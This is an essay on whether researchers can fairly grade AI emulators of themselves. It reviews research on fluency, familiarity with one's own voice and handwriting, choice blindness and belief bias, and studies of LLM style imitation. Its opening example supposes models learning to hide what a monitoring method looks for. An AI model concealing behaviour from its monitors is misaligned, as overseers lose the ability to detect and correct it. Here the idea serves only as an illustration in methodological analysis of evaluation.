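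Suppose an answer argues that a monitoring method will fail because models will learn to hide what the monitor looks for. The original researcher can check that the conclusion follows from the premises. But the claim that models will learn this is plausible, and the researcher doesn't know whether it is true, as with the statements Hasher and colleagues chose. A long argument may contain five or six such claims, and familiar phrasing could make each a little easier to accept. However, one obvious mistake could lead the researcher to reject the whole answer, even if it reads well.

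More time alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference in the effect among people who had five seconds or less to judge a statement, people who had longer, and people who had no time limit. However, people can do little with extra time on trivia, because they either know the answer or they don't, whereas they could use it to check the steps of an argument.

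### When ease is good evidence

Reber and Unkelbach argue that ease is often a good guide to truth. Repetition makes statements easy to process, and people mostly hear true statements, because speakers generally try to say what they believe and are often right. The Great Pyramid also has only one true height but any number of false ones, so people should come across the true figure more often than any particular false one. A person who trusts easy statements would then be right more often than not.

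They make the argument with Bayes' theorem:

P(true | easy) = P(easy | true) × P(true) / [P(easy | true) × P(true) + P(easy | false) × P(false)]

Reber and Unkelbach consider only statements a person has already encountered, and assume that an earlier encounter makes true and false statements equally easy to process. P(easy | true) and P(easy | false) are then equal, so P(true | easy) = P(true). If 90% of the statements someone has encountered are true, an easy one among them has a 90% chance of being true.

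The result depends heavily on which statements are included. A reviewer of their article supposed instead that the pool includes statements the person has never encountered, and that only one in 1,000 statements is true. The reviewer also supposed that a third of the true statements feel easy, compared with one in 1,000 of the false ones. An easy statement then has about a one in four chance of being true. In this example, ease makes a statement about 250 times as likely to be true as one picked at random, even though most easy statements are false.

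In Reber and Unkelbach's own calculation, by contrast, ease is useful because it marks a statement as one a person has met before, and most such statements are true. It doesn't help the person tell which of them are true. An emulator can break the link between ease and past exposure by producing new sentences that feel familiar to the original. Nobody has checked the claims in those sentences, and the original's past experience with similar-sounding claims may be no guide to whether they are true. Reber and Unkelbach themselves point out that a statement can feel easy because its structure resembles that of earlier statements, and that it may be false even if those were all true.

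For blind self-review, then, what matters is whether the emulator's sound answers feel easier to the original than its unsound ones. Suppose half of its answers are sound, and that 80% of the sound answers and 80% of the unsound ones read easily. An easy answer then has a 50% chance of being sound, exactly the same as before the original read it. Now suppose that only 60% of the unsound answers read easily:

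P(sound | easy) = 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 0.57

In this case ease is worth something, but not much.

There is reason to expect some difference of this kind, because a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one. Reber and Unkelbach describe experiments in which people processed sets of three related words more easily than unrelated sets, even when they didn't notice that the words were related. An expert might similarly stumble over a bad inference before being able to say what is wrong with it, so training an original to ignore that feeling would be a mistake.

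Agreeing with a text also makes it easier to read. In a set of experiments, 712 people found statements they knew to be true easier to read than statements they knew to be false. When they did not know which statements were true, the true ones were no easier to read, so the effect seems to depend on what people believe rather than on what is true.

This limits how far the objection can help an original who already agrees with the emulator. Suppose 80% of the original's published opinions are right and the emulator repeats them faithfully. Then 80% of the emulator's claims will also be right, which may be quite good. But the original finds those claims easy to read mostly because they match opinions the original already held, so that ease shouldn't make anyone more confident in them than the original was before the review.

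People can learn to treat ease of reading as a sign that a statement is false, at least for a while. In a 2007 experiment by Unkelbach, participants practised on statements whose truth they knew, printed in high or low contrast. For some participants, all the easy-to-read statements were false and all the hard-to-read ones were true. When they later judged unfamiliar statements, they were more likely to believe the hard-to-read ones. The lesson carried over from print contrast to repetition, so that repeated statements also seemed less true. A researcher who has just caught several polished but flawed answers from their emulator may likewise start to distrust anything that sounds like their own writing, including good answers.

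## How people judge their own work when they do not know it is theirs

Researchers have sometimes mixed people's own work into a set of samples and asked them to judge it without telling them it was theirs. This is closer to blind self-review than the experiments with octagons and trivia, because everyone has years of experience with their own voice and handwriting. People tend to rate their own voice higher than others rate it, even when they don't seem to recognise it. But when people unknowingly judged arguments they had written, more than half rejected them. No published experiment appears to have had writers blindly grade their own prose, so it is uncertain which of these results an original's grades would resemble.

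### Disguised voices, hands and stories

Around 1930, Werner Wolff, a psychology student in Berlin, collected samples from people, often without their knowledge. He recorded them speaking a sentence into a dictation machine. He photographed their profiles while they looked into a stereoscope, and their hands while they thought they were taking a reaction-time test. He inked over sleeves, watches and much of each head to make it harder for people to recognise themselves. He also asked them to retell the fairy tale "Jorinde and Joringel" and kept a written record of what they said.

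Participants later judged the character of the person behind each sample, and some of the samples were their own. They were much worse at identifying their own recorded voice than other people's voices. They also judged their own samples either more favourably or more harshly than other people's.

An average can hide a reaction like this. Suppose an original adds two points to half of the emulator's answers and takes two points off the other half, purely because they all sound like the original. Style would have affected every grade, but the average would stay the same, and an organiser who looked only at averages would conclude that style made no difference.

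Wolff's participants were judging character, though, not quality. Someone can think a storyteller is vain and still think the story is well told.

Later researchers concentrated on the favourable judgements and disagreed about what caused them. *Unrecognized self-judgments, experiments related to the "Wolff-phenomenon"* (Wippler-De Bruin, 1972) compares three explanations.

Wolff's own psychoanalytic explanation was that people repress the knowledge that the sample is theirs, and then describe the person they unconsciously wish to be. Wippler-De Bruin finds this the least satisfactory of the three explanations. Repression is supposed to keep painful feelings out of awareness, so it is odd for it to produce flattering judgements. To explain this, Wolff added an inner ideal that counteracts the painful feeling, which seems rather ad hoc.

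Huntley, who took up Wolff's work in 1940, thought that people strive for self-esteem automatically and may not be able to report doing it. On this account, people judge their own work most flatteringly when they half-recognise it, because they then feel threatened and want to justify themselves. When they fully recognise it, they judge it more moderately because they don't want to seem pretentious.

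If Huntley was right, an original who half-suspects that an answer is theirs could be more biased than one who is sure of it. An original who is sure might even mark the answer down out of modesty. A blinding check that only accepts "mine" or "not mine" would not distinguish suspicion from certainty.

The third explanation is familiarity. Each new sample makes the judge slightly insecure, and their own sample is reassuring because it is, in Wippler-De Bruin's words, "a familiar stimulus in an unfamiliar context". This resembles Zajonc's idea that exposure reduces wariness. It also implies that the advantage of the judge's own sample depends on the other samples, as Mrkva and Van Boven found with repeated exposure. Prose that sounds like the judge's own should gain more among answers by strangers than among answers by close colleagues.

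Wippler-De Bruin also tried to predict who would judge themselves favourably, using distorted samples of handwriting. The hypothesis was that favourable judgements would be related to extraversion. The data did not support it, although there were hints of a more complicated relationship. So no obvious personality test would tell an organiser which researchers will favour their own style.

People may favour their own work because it feels familiar, or out of self-esteem, because they dimly sense that it is theirs. If familiarity is the cause, they should also somewhat favour the prose of a colleague they have read for years. If self-esteem is the cause, they should not favour the colleague's prose, but they might still favour a good imitation of their own.

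### One's own voice and a friend's voice

Voices are convenient for testing this because people can say the same words and differ only in how they sound. Hughes and Harrison (2013), in *I like my voice better*, asked 80 men and women to rate the attractiveness of recorded voices without telling them that their own was included. According to Hearing Review's *Study Says We Actually Like Our Own Voice*, the recordings were of people counting from 1 to 10, and each participant heard three samples of their own voice. The researchers believe that most participants did not realise they were hearing themselves.

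Participants rated their own voices as more attractive than other people rated those voices, and as more attractive than the other voices they heard. Generosity could explain the first result, because a generous rater scores every voice higher than other raters do, and having a pleasant voice could explain the second. But the two results together are hard to explain by either generosity or the quality of the voices.

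The same reasoning applies to blind self-review. An original who gives the emulator's answers 8 out of 10 and everyone else's 6 may be right that they are better. If colleagues with the same expertise give all the answers 6, the gap needs another explanation. The original might be favoring a familiar style, but might also agree with the answers or understand them better than the colleagues do.

Counting to ten has no content to evaluate, so raters could judge only the sound. That makes the preference easier to interpret but less relevant to a page of argument, where the reader has much more to judge. Attractiveness is also more a matter of taste than the soundness of an inference is.

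To separate self-regard from familiarity, Peng, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanism underlying the self‐enhancement effect of voice attractiveness evaluation*, had participants rate their own voice, a friend's voice and strangers' voices. Participants preferred their own voice to strangers' voices whether or not they recognised it, but preferred their friend's voice only if they recognised it.

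The participants also did a task that measured how strongly they associated themselves with positive things. People with a stronger association had a greater preference for their own voice, but not for their friend's. Peng and colleagues conclude that familiarity and a positive view of oneself both contribute to this preference, and that the positive view can do so without people noticing.

This is some evidence against the simplest version of the familiarity worry. An unrecognised friend's voice should still be easier to process than a stranger's, but listeners did not reliably rate it higher. When people recognised the friend, they may have been rating the friend as much as the voice, which would be a label effect. But a friend's voice is less familiar than one's own, and people who fail to recognise a friend may be those who know the friend's voice least well. The familiarity may therefore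 have been too weak to have a detectable effect.

The same bias could affect researchers who review an emulator's text, even though they did not write it. Participants who did not recognise their own voice had only its sound to go on, so whatever raised their ratings must have come from the recording. A perfect imitation of the recording would have contained the same cues and should have had the same effect. The voice studies did not test imitations, so they do not show how closely an emulator has to match the original before this happens.

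Speakers normally hear themselves partly through the bones of the skull, so a recording sounds different from the voice they know. Many people dislike recordings that they know are of themselves. Researchers reading their own sentences, by contrast, see exactly the words they wrote, so the text should match their memory better than a recording does, and may be both easier to recognize and more familiar.

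Whether people recognise themselves may also depend on how they feel. In Gur and Sackeim's *Self-deception* (1979), people who had experienced failure more often misidentified their own voice, while people who had experienced success more often misidentified other people's voices, presumably as their own. Gur and Sackeim interpreted some of these mistakes as self-deception, but critics replied that the data don't require that interpretation.

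For blind self-review, the pattern matters more than its disputed cause. A researcher who has just read several poor answers might be less willing to accept the next one as their own. Their guesses about authorship would then depend partly on their mood, not only on how closely the text resembles their writing.

### Letters shaped like one's own

A handwriting experiment comes closer to an emulator's situation, because it tested things that resembled people's own work but weren't theirs. Mangas Afonso, Keizer and colleagues (2024), in *Familiarity Effect in the Perception of Handwriting*, had people copy sentences by hand and identified the letter shapes each person used consistently. They then gave each person a survey showing two versions of certain letters, one shaped as the person wrote it and one shaped differently.

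The researchers digitally drew pronounceable nonsense words containing the letters, so participants never saw their own handwriting, only words with a letter formed the way they would form it. They rated each word from 1 to 100 for how friendly, trustworthy and readable it seemed, and guessed the writer's age and gender. The two versions of a letter never appeared back to back. In an earlier pilot with 30 people, nobody mentioned that the letter shapes had changed.

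The analysis included 422 people. Familiar shapes seemed friendlier, and the gap grew with the difference between the two versions:

| Difference between the two letter shapes | Extra friendliness of the familiar shape, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Low | 1.2 (not reliable) |
| Medium | 2.9 (borderline) |
| High | 6.1 |

Mangas Afonso and colleagues give no standardised effect sizes, but their test statistics imply an average effect on friendliness of about 0.22 standard deviations of the difference between paired ratings. If those differences follow a bell curve, about 59 people in 100 would rate the familiar letters as friendlier, rising to about 61 in 100 for the most different pairs. These effects are modest, but they came from a single letter shape in a nonsense word, and an emulator may match an original on hundreds of features at once. Nobody knows whether such small effects add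 up, or whether the first few matches produce most of the effect.

The trustworthiness result would matter more to someone grading arguments, but its direction is less certain than that of the friendliness result. Mangas Afonso and colleagues report that familiar shapes also seemed more trustworthy, and the gaps in their table are about 4 to 5 points. However, the minus signs in that table would mean that people trusted the familiar shapes less. This could easily be a mistake in how they set out the table.

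Familiar shapes did not seem any more readable. If ease of reading made them seem friendlier, people apparently did not notice the ease.

Participants also did not think the familiar letters came from someone closer to their own age or more likely to share their gender, so there is no sign that they imagined a writer like themselves and then favoured that person.

The friendliness result could also arise if everyone finds common letter shapes friendlier, including people who don't write them. In most of the pairs, one version of the letter is probably more common than the other, so more participants would write it and it would count as the familiar shape more often. Familiar shapes would then get higher ratings even if people had no special preference for their own. The analysis does not separate these possibilities. Similarly, an original might be favouring their own style or just ordinary,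 readable prose.

Handwriting may also be a special case. Brain studies that Mangas Afonso and colleagues review suggest that seeing handwritten letters activates areas involved in writing them, most strongly for letters in a person's own hand. Printed letters do not produce this activation, so an original reading typed answers would get no help from the memory of hand movements.

A company that designs typefaces funded the study as part of its research on script fonts. The researchers caution that the bias might be too small to affect how an ordinary reader sees a text.

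### The missing experiment on prose

Prose style, like a voice, is a lifelong habit that its owner barely notices, but prose also contains claims that a reader can check, as an argument does. Researchers have tested whether language models prefer their own text, but nobody appears to have published the equivalent experiment in which people blindly grade their own prose alongside similar prose by others.

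Wolff's study of retold fairy tales may be the closest case to blind review of one's own writing. Participants judged a record of their own words, with no face or voice to recognise. But they had spoken the words instead of composing and revising them, and they judged the narrator's character rather than the quality of the text.

The voice and handwriting studies give little indication of what such an experiment would find. Few people work at their voice or handwriting as adults, whereas researchers edit their prose for years and may be tired of some of their habits. But they chose many of their other habits because they think a good argument should sound that way. An original who believes in short sentences will find an emulator's short sentences clear, and would defend that judgement if asked.

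To be useful here, the experiment would need an imitation of each writer's style as well as the writer's own work. Writers remember some of what they have written, so they might prefer their own work because they remember the content. An imitation on a new subject would avoid that problem. The experiment would also need grades from other experts, for the same reason Hughes and Harrison needed other people to rate the voices.

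### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

Psychologists have run a version of the experiment with reasoning, using choice blindness, people's frequent failure to notice when someone swaps a choice they made for another. In a 2012 study, people filled in a survey about moral principles, and the experimenters used sleight of hand to reverse some of their answers. More than half of the participants often missed the switch and then argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said.

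This finding alone is a reason to be cautious about asking originals whether an answer is what they would have said. If people can defend the reverse of an opinion they gave minutes earlier, an original may accept an emulator's version of their view even when it is wrong. The risk is probably smaller for a position the researcher has argued for in print than for a moral question in a survey. But it could be substantial for questions the researcher has hardly thought about, where an emulator would be most useful.

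*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2015) used the same trick to make people judge their own arguments as if they came from someone else. The study recruited 237 people online and gave them five short logic problems, each with an unstated premise and five possible answers. In a problem of this kind, a shelf might hold several novels, none of them signed, and participants would have to choose what follows about the books on the shelf. The correct answer is that some of the books are not signed, since the shelf may hold other books too. A tempting wrong answer is that none of the books are signed.

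Participants chose an answer to each problem and wrote an explanation. Then they saw the problems again, each with a reminder of their own answer, along with an answer and explanation they thought came from another participant. They could keep their answer or change it.

On the fourth problem, the reminder was false. Participants who had chosen a wrong answer read that they had chosen the right one, and those who had chosen the right answer read that they had chosen the most common wrong one. The experimenters presented each participant's real answer and explanation as the other participant's. At the end, they described the trick and asked participants whether they had noticed it.

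A second experiment with 174 people added a stage at the beginning, in which participants gave a quick, intuitive answer. They then saw each problem again, wrote an argument for their answer and could change it. The rest was the same as before. The results of the two experiments were very similar:

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants recruited | 237 | 174 |
| Said they had noticed the trick | 53% | 46% |
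| Unaware participants in the analysis | 108 | 86 |
| Unaware participants who rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejections when the argument's answer was invalid | 66% | 69% |
| Rejections when the argument's answer was valid | 41% | 43% |

So more than half of the unaware participants rejected an argument they had written themselves a few minutes earlier. They were also more likely to reject it when its answer was wrong. The share of these participants who had the right answer to that problem rose from 41% to 62% in the first experiment and from 43% to 64% in the second.

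People were far less critical of their own answers while writing justifications. In the second experiment, most kept their quick answer when they had to justify it. Across the five problems, participants changed 13% of valid answers and 17% of invalid ones, a difference too small to be reliable. Average scores did not improve from the quick answers to the justified ones, so seeing the problems a second time was not enough to help.

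Trouche and colleagues call this selective laziness. They connect it to the theory that people reason mainly to argue with others. Someone making a case can start with a weak argument without much risk, because the listener will point out its flaws. The listener has to be more careful, since accepting a bad argument could mislead them.

This result is encouraging for blind self-review. An original who thinks an answer might be a stranger's may check it more carefully than their own draft, which gives an organiser a reason to hide the source even if labels otherwise have little effect on grades. An original may also grade their own old work poorly, so an organiser who includes such work for comparison shouldn't take a poor grade as a sign that the review has gone wrong.

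The rejections were informative, but only moderately so. Combining the two experiments, unaware participants accepted 58% of their arguments for valid answers and 33% of those for invalid ones. If half of all the arguments were for valid answers, the chance that an accepted argument was one of them would be:

P(valid | accepted) = 0.58 × 0.5 / (0.58 × 0.5 + 0.33 × 0.5) ≈ 0.64

An expert should do better than this on problems in their own field, although those problems are also much harder.

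### Why these rejections do not rule out a style bias

These experiments don't show whether familiar wording protects a bad argument from rejection, because nobody varied the style. Participants rejected most of the invalid arguments written in their own words, but the rate might have been 75% instead of 66% if the wording had been unfamiliar. To measure the effect, the experimenters would have had to show some people the same argument in somebody else's words. Comparing these results with those for the other four problems doesn't settle the question, because the experimenters wrote those arguments, which may have been better or worse than the participants' own.

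The participants also believed that they had given a different answer. Some may have rejected the argument out of loyalty to that answer, without examining either closely. Loyalty alone would not explain why they rejected invalid arguments more often than valid ones. But the trick always paired an invalid argument with a reminder that the participant had chosen the valid answer. Seeing the right answer presented as their own may have helped people realise that it was right, and they could then have kept it without finding the flaw in the argument. An original grading a single answer usually gets no such hint.

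About half of the participants said they had noticed the trick, and the main analysis left them out. Many of them probably had not noticed, since only 32% in the first experiment and 40% in the second could name the problem that had changed. Leaving them all out makes it more likely that the remaining participants were unaware, but it also skews the sample. In the first experiment, 64% of people who had solved the problem correctly said they had noticed, compared with 41% of those who had not. In the second, the figures were 61% and 30%. The results therefore describe people who were worse than average at the task. People with distinctive ways of explaining themselves may also have been more likely to notice, and familiar style would matter most for them.

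A high proportion of participants apparently did not recognize their own arguments, even though they had written them only minutes before. But these were brief explanations of logic problems, which leave little room for personal style. A page of a researcher's prose has many more features that could reveal who wrote it.

Finally, each logic problem had one correct answer that followed from the premises. A research argument can be reasonable without being conclusive, and experts may disagree about whether it is reasonable. This leaves more room for things other than logic to influence the original's judgment.

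### When the original already agrees

These experiments may differ most from blind self-review in whether people agree with the work they are judging. Trouche and colleagues made people disagree with their own arguments, whereas an emulator trained on a researcher's papers will usually reach conclusions the researcher already accepts.

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true. Here is an example:

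> All mammals breathe air. Whales breathe air. So whales are mammals.

The conclusion is true, but it does not follow from the premises. Replacing "whales" with "lizards" keeps the form of the argument and makes the mistake obvious. People who already know that whales are mammals have little reason to look for the mistake.

A 1983 study by Evans, Barston and Pollard found that people more readily judge an argument valid when they agree with its conclusion. Trouche and colleagues emphasise the study's finding that people who agree with the conclusion are also worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. So agreement both raises grades and makes them less informative about the reasoning.

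A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that when an original disagrees with a conclusion, they accept 58% of sound arguments for it and 33% of unsound ones, like the unaware participants in the experiments. When the original agrees with the conclusion, they accept 90% of sound arguments and 80% of unsound ones. The emulator always reaches conclusions the original shares, while a general-purpose model always reaches conclusions the original rejects. Half of each model's arguments are sound.

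The original would accept about 85% of the emulator's arguments and about 45% of the other model's, even though the two reason equally well. An accepted argument from the emulator would have a 53% chance of being sound, compared with 64% for one from the other model. Style plays no part in this example, so putting every answer into the same neutral wording would not change the gap.

Real differences in agreement will be smaller than the gap between full agreement and full disagreement, and experts may be less prone to belief bias in their own field. An original researcher may also know the weak points of their own position unusually well and judge poor defenses of it harshly. It seems unsafe to rely on either possibility without testing it.

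An original who has good reasons to believe a conclusion can rightly use them when judging whether it is true. The problem arises when the organiser wants to know whether the emulator's argument supports the conclusion, and the original instead judges whether the conclusion is true. Asking for the two judgements separately might help, although people who believe a conclusion may still find the argument for it more convincing.

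Familiar style could make the problem worse. If the first paragraph sounds like their own writing, researchers may expect to agree with the rest and read it less critically. No study here tested this, but style could affect a grade this way without making any particular claim seem more true.

The emulator's answers are therefore especially useful when they disagree with the original's views, because the original then has a reason to look for mistakes and a good grade means more. Answers to questions on which the original has no settled view should also be more informative than restatements of the original's published opinions. When the emulator and another model reach the same conclusion, the original's agreement with it can't favour either of them, though the emulator may still gain by giving the original's own reasons.

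## Checking how closely the emulator copies the original's style

A preference for familiar style can favour the emulator only if its answers sound more like the original than the competing answers do. If the emulator writes the same generic prose as any other chatbot, a high grade must have another cause, such as better reasoning or a conclusion the original already accepted. An organiser can check how closely the styles match before the review starts, without using the original's time.

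How closely the emulator copies the original's style will depend mostly on how the developers built it. A model given a few writing samples in its instructions usually imitates a person poorly. A model trained further on the person's collected works can imitate well enough to confuse people who know the writing, and sometimes the writer. But a model that writes like someone may still reason quite differently, and few tests of imitation measure this.

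### Telling imitation from copying

In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six models on 100 Amazon reviewers. They gave each model three reviews by the same person, about 2,100 words in all, and asked for a new review of a different type of product in that person's style. They scored the results with software that places texts by the same author close together. On average, two real reviews by one person were 0.20 apart, and reviews by different people were 0.37 apart. They counted an imitation as a success if it was less than 0.26 from the person's real reviews, the cut-off that best separated same-author pairs from different-author pairs.

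Most of the models failed almost every time. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 32.5% of attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 1.5%. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. The tests ended in January 2026, so newer models may do better. But Gupta and Ishihara picked reviewers whose style hardly varied from one review to the next, and most people are probably harder to imitate.

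Gemini's lead came largely from copying. When Gupta and Ishihara compared three of each person's reviews with the same person's other three, they found 58 identical sentences across all 100 people. Gemini's reviews shared 743 identical sentences with the samples in its prompt, even though these comparisons involved fewer reviews. In a second prompt, they instructed the models not to copy sentences or phrases, but Gemini still copied 690 sentences. It also reused sentences with small substitutions. One reviewer had complained that the hard part would be convincing Fitbit to implement something, and Gemini replaced "fitbit" with "the developers".

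In a blind self-review, copied sentences could reveal the source, while new sentences in the same style might only feel familiar. A single similarity score can't distinguish these cases, so the organiser has to check for copied sentences separately.

However, people repeat themselves, so an emulator that never uses any of the original's stock phrases may be a poor imitation. Most of the models reused less of a reviewer's wording than the reviewers themselves did. GPT 5.2 had only two or three identical sentences under each prompt.

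Some people were also easier to imitate than others. For five of the six models, imitations were closer when a person's real reviews resembled one another more (rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.66). Having an unusual style made no reliable difference. Part of the correlation may be geometric, because a new text tends to be farther from a scattered set of texts than from a tight cluster. Still, a researcher whose papers, blog posts and emails all sound alike is probably easier to imitate than one who adjusts to each audience.

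### Prompting and fine-tuning give opposite results

The models in that comparison had only a few samples to work from. Developers can instead fine-tune a model, which means training it further on chosen texts. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the two approaches and found that expert readers reversed their preference when the models were fine-tuned.

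Chakrabarty and colleagues recruited 28 writers from leading US creative-writing programmes. These writers and three models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. All of them worked from the same instructions, which gave 20 excerpts from the author, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the passage should contain. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors from the list.

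The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of passages, one by a writer and one by a model, without knowing which was which. None of the writers judged their own passages. For the style question, readers also saw a real excerpt by the author.

| Readers and question | Chose the prompted model | Chose the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
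| Trained writers: better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

The percentages for prompted models come from the study's odds ratios. The 74% corresponds to an odds ratio of 8.16, which sounds more dramatic but describes the same result.

Copying doesn't seem to explain the reversal. The training data excluded the excerpts that the passages were based on, and Chakrabarty and colleagues found little overlap in wording between the models' passages and the authors' real text. Fine-tuning removed much of the generic AI style. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, cliché density explained about 16% of the link between detectability and the trained writers' preferences, and afterwards it explained almost none.

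The quality ratings are more worrying for blind self-review than the style ratings. Both kinds of model received detailed instructions about content, so much of the improvement from 27% to 58% presumably came from wording. If wording can change trained writers' quality ratings that much, it could also affect how a researcher grades an argument. But wording is a large part of quality in fiction, so the writers may have been right that the fine-tuned passages were better. They also weren't reading imitations of their own writing, so the result can't show whether people especially like their own style.

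The models also faced an easier comparison than they would in some blind self-reviews. Their imitations of Atwood, for example, were judged against another writer's imitation, never against Atwood's own writing. A model can imitate an author better than a talented writer does and still fall well short of the author.

Fine-tuning and generating 100,000 words together cost a median of only $81 per author. Authors with more published text weren't noticeably easier to imitate. But all of them had published books, so this doesn't show how well fine-tuning works for a researcher with a dozen short papers, many of them co-authored.

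Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, seem to reach a less impressive result with 400 everyday writers of news articles, emails, forum posts and blogs. They gave models five samples of a person's writing and a summary of a real text by that person, and asked for a new version. They then used software to judge whether the new version and the real text had the same author. The software judged the author to be the same for about 95% to 97% of news articles and emails, 50% to 66% of forum posts and only 17% to 21% of blog posts.

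Even the high figures mostly don't reflect personal style. When the models got the summary but no writing samples, the software still classed 93% to 94% of the news articles and about 85% of the emails as matches. Those matches must have come from the content, the genre or both. An organiser could likewise credit the emulator with copying the original's style because their research memos are similar, when any competent research memo would be. The general-purpose model's answers to the same questions provide the necessary comparison.

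These results are consistent if we consider how the models were trained. Wang and colleagues left out fine-tuning because ordinary users rarely have enough text or money for it. Their models therefore resemble the prompted models whose writing trained writers usually rejected, even when those models had 20 excerpts to imitate. Extra samples don't seem to solve the problem, since going from two to ten made little difference in Wang and colleagues' tests. Fame doesn't explain the good results either, because Atwood was just as famous when the prompted models tried to write like her.

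Another difference between the tests is that the software had to decide whether a text could be the person's own, while the readers only had to say which of two imitations was closer. A blind self-review is more like the readers' task, because an emulator that sounds more like the original than its competitors do could have an advantage even if its writing would never pass as the original's.

The organiser should find out how the developers built the emulator. One method in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* has a model analyse a researcher's papers and condense the results into a single instruction. The instruction covers the researcher's preferred logic and strategy and lists three to five characteristic keywords or phrasing habits. An emulator built this way might repeat a few characteristic phrases but miss the rhythm of the researcher's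 sentences. It would then sound more like a parody, and the researcher would probably notice.

The organiser should also check what a developer means by "style". *MirrorMind*, for example, counts picking a scientist's next paper as a test of style, but a model could do well on it without writing anything like the scientist.

### Writers who read imitations of themselves

Two writers have tested imitations of their own work on readers. Both tests come closer to a blind self-review than a study of strangers' prose does, though neither was one.

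The novelist and journalist Vauhini Vara persuaded Tuhin Chakrabarty, who led the fine-tuning study, to fine-tune a model on her writing. She then mixed real passages with the model's and asked friends to sort them. According to Lit Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us*, even the novelist Karan Mahajan, who has known Vara's writing for decades, could not tell them apart. Vara could not always find her own voice in the samples either. The model had imitated part of a novel she had not yet published, so copying seems an unlikely explanation for the resemblance.

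Vara made the test hard on purpose by choosing some real passages that might pass for AI, so the readers' confusion is weaker evidence about Vara's writing as a whole than it first seems. Nobody graded the passages for quality, so the test doesn't show whether Vara would have preferred the imitations. Vara might even have liked them less, since learning that readers had mistaken real passages for AI made Vara want to revise the novel to sound less predictable.

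V. V. Ganeshananthan, one of the hosts of that conversation, described a related experience. A professor had sent some student essays about Ganeshananthan's novel *Brotherless Night*, and one of them attributed a sentence to the book. The sentence sounded right, but Ganeshananthan couldn't remember writing it, and a search showed that it wasn't in the book. An organiser therefore needs a record of where each text came from, and shouldn't rely on the original's memory to decide who wrote a passage.

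In *Can AI Replace Me Already?*, the political essayist Richard Hanania ran a larger test. He wrote two short articles and had Claude Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT write competing versions of each. The prompts gave the topic, the opinions and the main arguments, so the models supplied little except the wording. Online readers then tried to pick the real article from the three. For an article about a Senate primary, 67% of 613 readers chose correctly, about twice the 33% expected from guessing. For an article about housing policy, only 47% of 592 readers chose correctly, and 38% chose Claude's version.

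Regular readers of Hanania did about as well as people less familiar with the work. Readers who felt confident were more often right, although confidence was a poor guide among older readers. Colleagues who have read an original's papers for years may therefore be worse at spotting an imitation than they or the organiser would expect. But the participants were volunteers from social media, and regularly reading someone's essays isn't the same as working with them.

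Claude's version of the housing article mocked people who admire El Salvador's government but "couldn't name three Salvadoran cabinet ministers". Hanania can't name one, and thinks the crime figures matter much more than the names. The insult sounds like him but relies on a standard of evidence he rejects. Of the 32 readers who mentioned El Salvador or its president when explaining their choice, 22 chose the wrong article. One of them cited the dismissive attitude as typical of the author.

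This supports asking originals to review their emulators, because Hanania noticed a claim that didn't fit where readers saw a familiar attitude. But Hanania already knew that Claude had written it. In a blind review, the original might have enjoyed the joke without questioning the claim.

### Imitations that sound right and reason badly

Political essays and fiction are still quite different from research. An older experiment used philosophy, where the quality of the argument matters more. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten questions, collected four answers to each from the model without selecting for quality, and asked people to pick Dennett's answer from the five.

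Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work identified his real answer 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and Schwitzgebel and colleagues had expected at least 80%. Readers of a philosophy blog were right 48% of the time. People recruited online, most of whom had never heard of Dennett, were right 24% of the time.

Some of the experts' success came from a superficial clue. They did best on two questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, whom Dennett called "Dave" and "Jerry". The model never used their first names.

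On two other questions, more experts chose one of the model's answers than chose Dennett's. One of them asked whether a robot could have beliefs. Only 5 of the 25 experts picked Dennett's answer, which seemed to conflict with some of his early work. Eleven picked an answer from the model that mentioned real robots at MIT. Eight picked another of the model's answers, which argued that a chess computer's internal representations are no more wonderful than a person's, as though someone had claimed they were. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe this as an error few humans would make.

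The experts were judging who wrote the answer, so they may have noticed the odd argument and still found the answer the most like Dennett. A successful imitation is therefore weak evidence of good reasoning. Schwitzgebel and colleagues treat the experts' difficulty as an indirect sign that the model's answers were good, but the experts could have had the same difficulty if the model had merely learned Dennett's favourite topics and turns of phrase. The model could also make serious mistakes. In one answer, it doubted that chimpanzees can suffer and compared treating animals well to treating a stone well. Experts rated that answer 1.2 out of 5 for resemblance to Dennett.

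The model also seems to have overdone the style. It used 124 different five-word strings from Dennett's published work in 3,240 words, or about 38 per thousand words. Dennett's own answers contained 18 in 745 words, or about 24 per thousand. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the model might be a "supernormal" Dennett, more prone to his favourite phrasing than he is himself. The sample of real answers is small, but if the model does exaggerate, reviewers who like their own style might like the exaggerated version even more, or find it irritating.

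*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) gives clearer evidence that style can improve without accuracy, because the answers could be checked. The researchers trained small open models to imitate ChatGPT, using its output. In blind comparisons, crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

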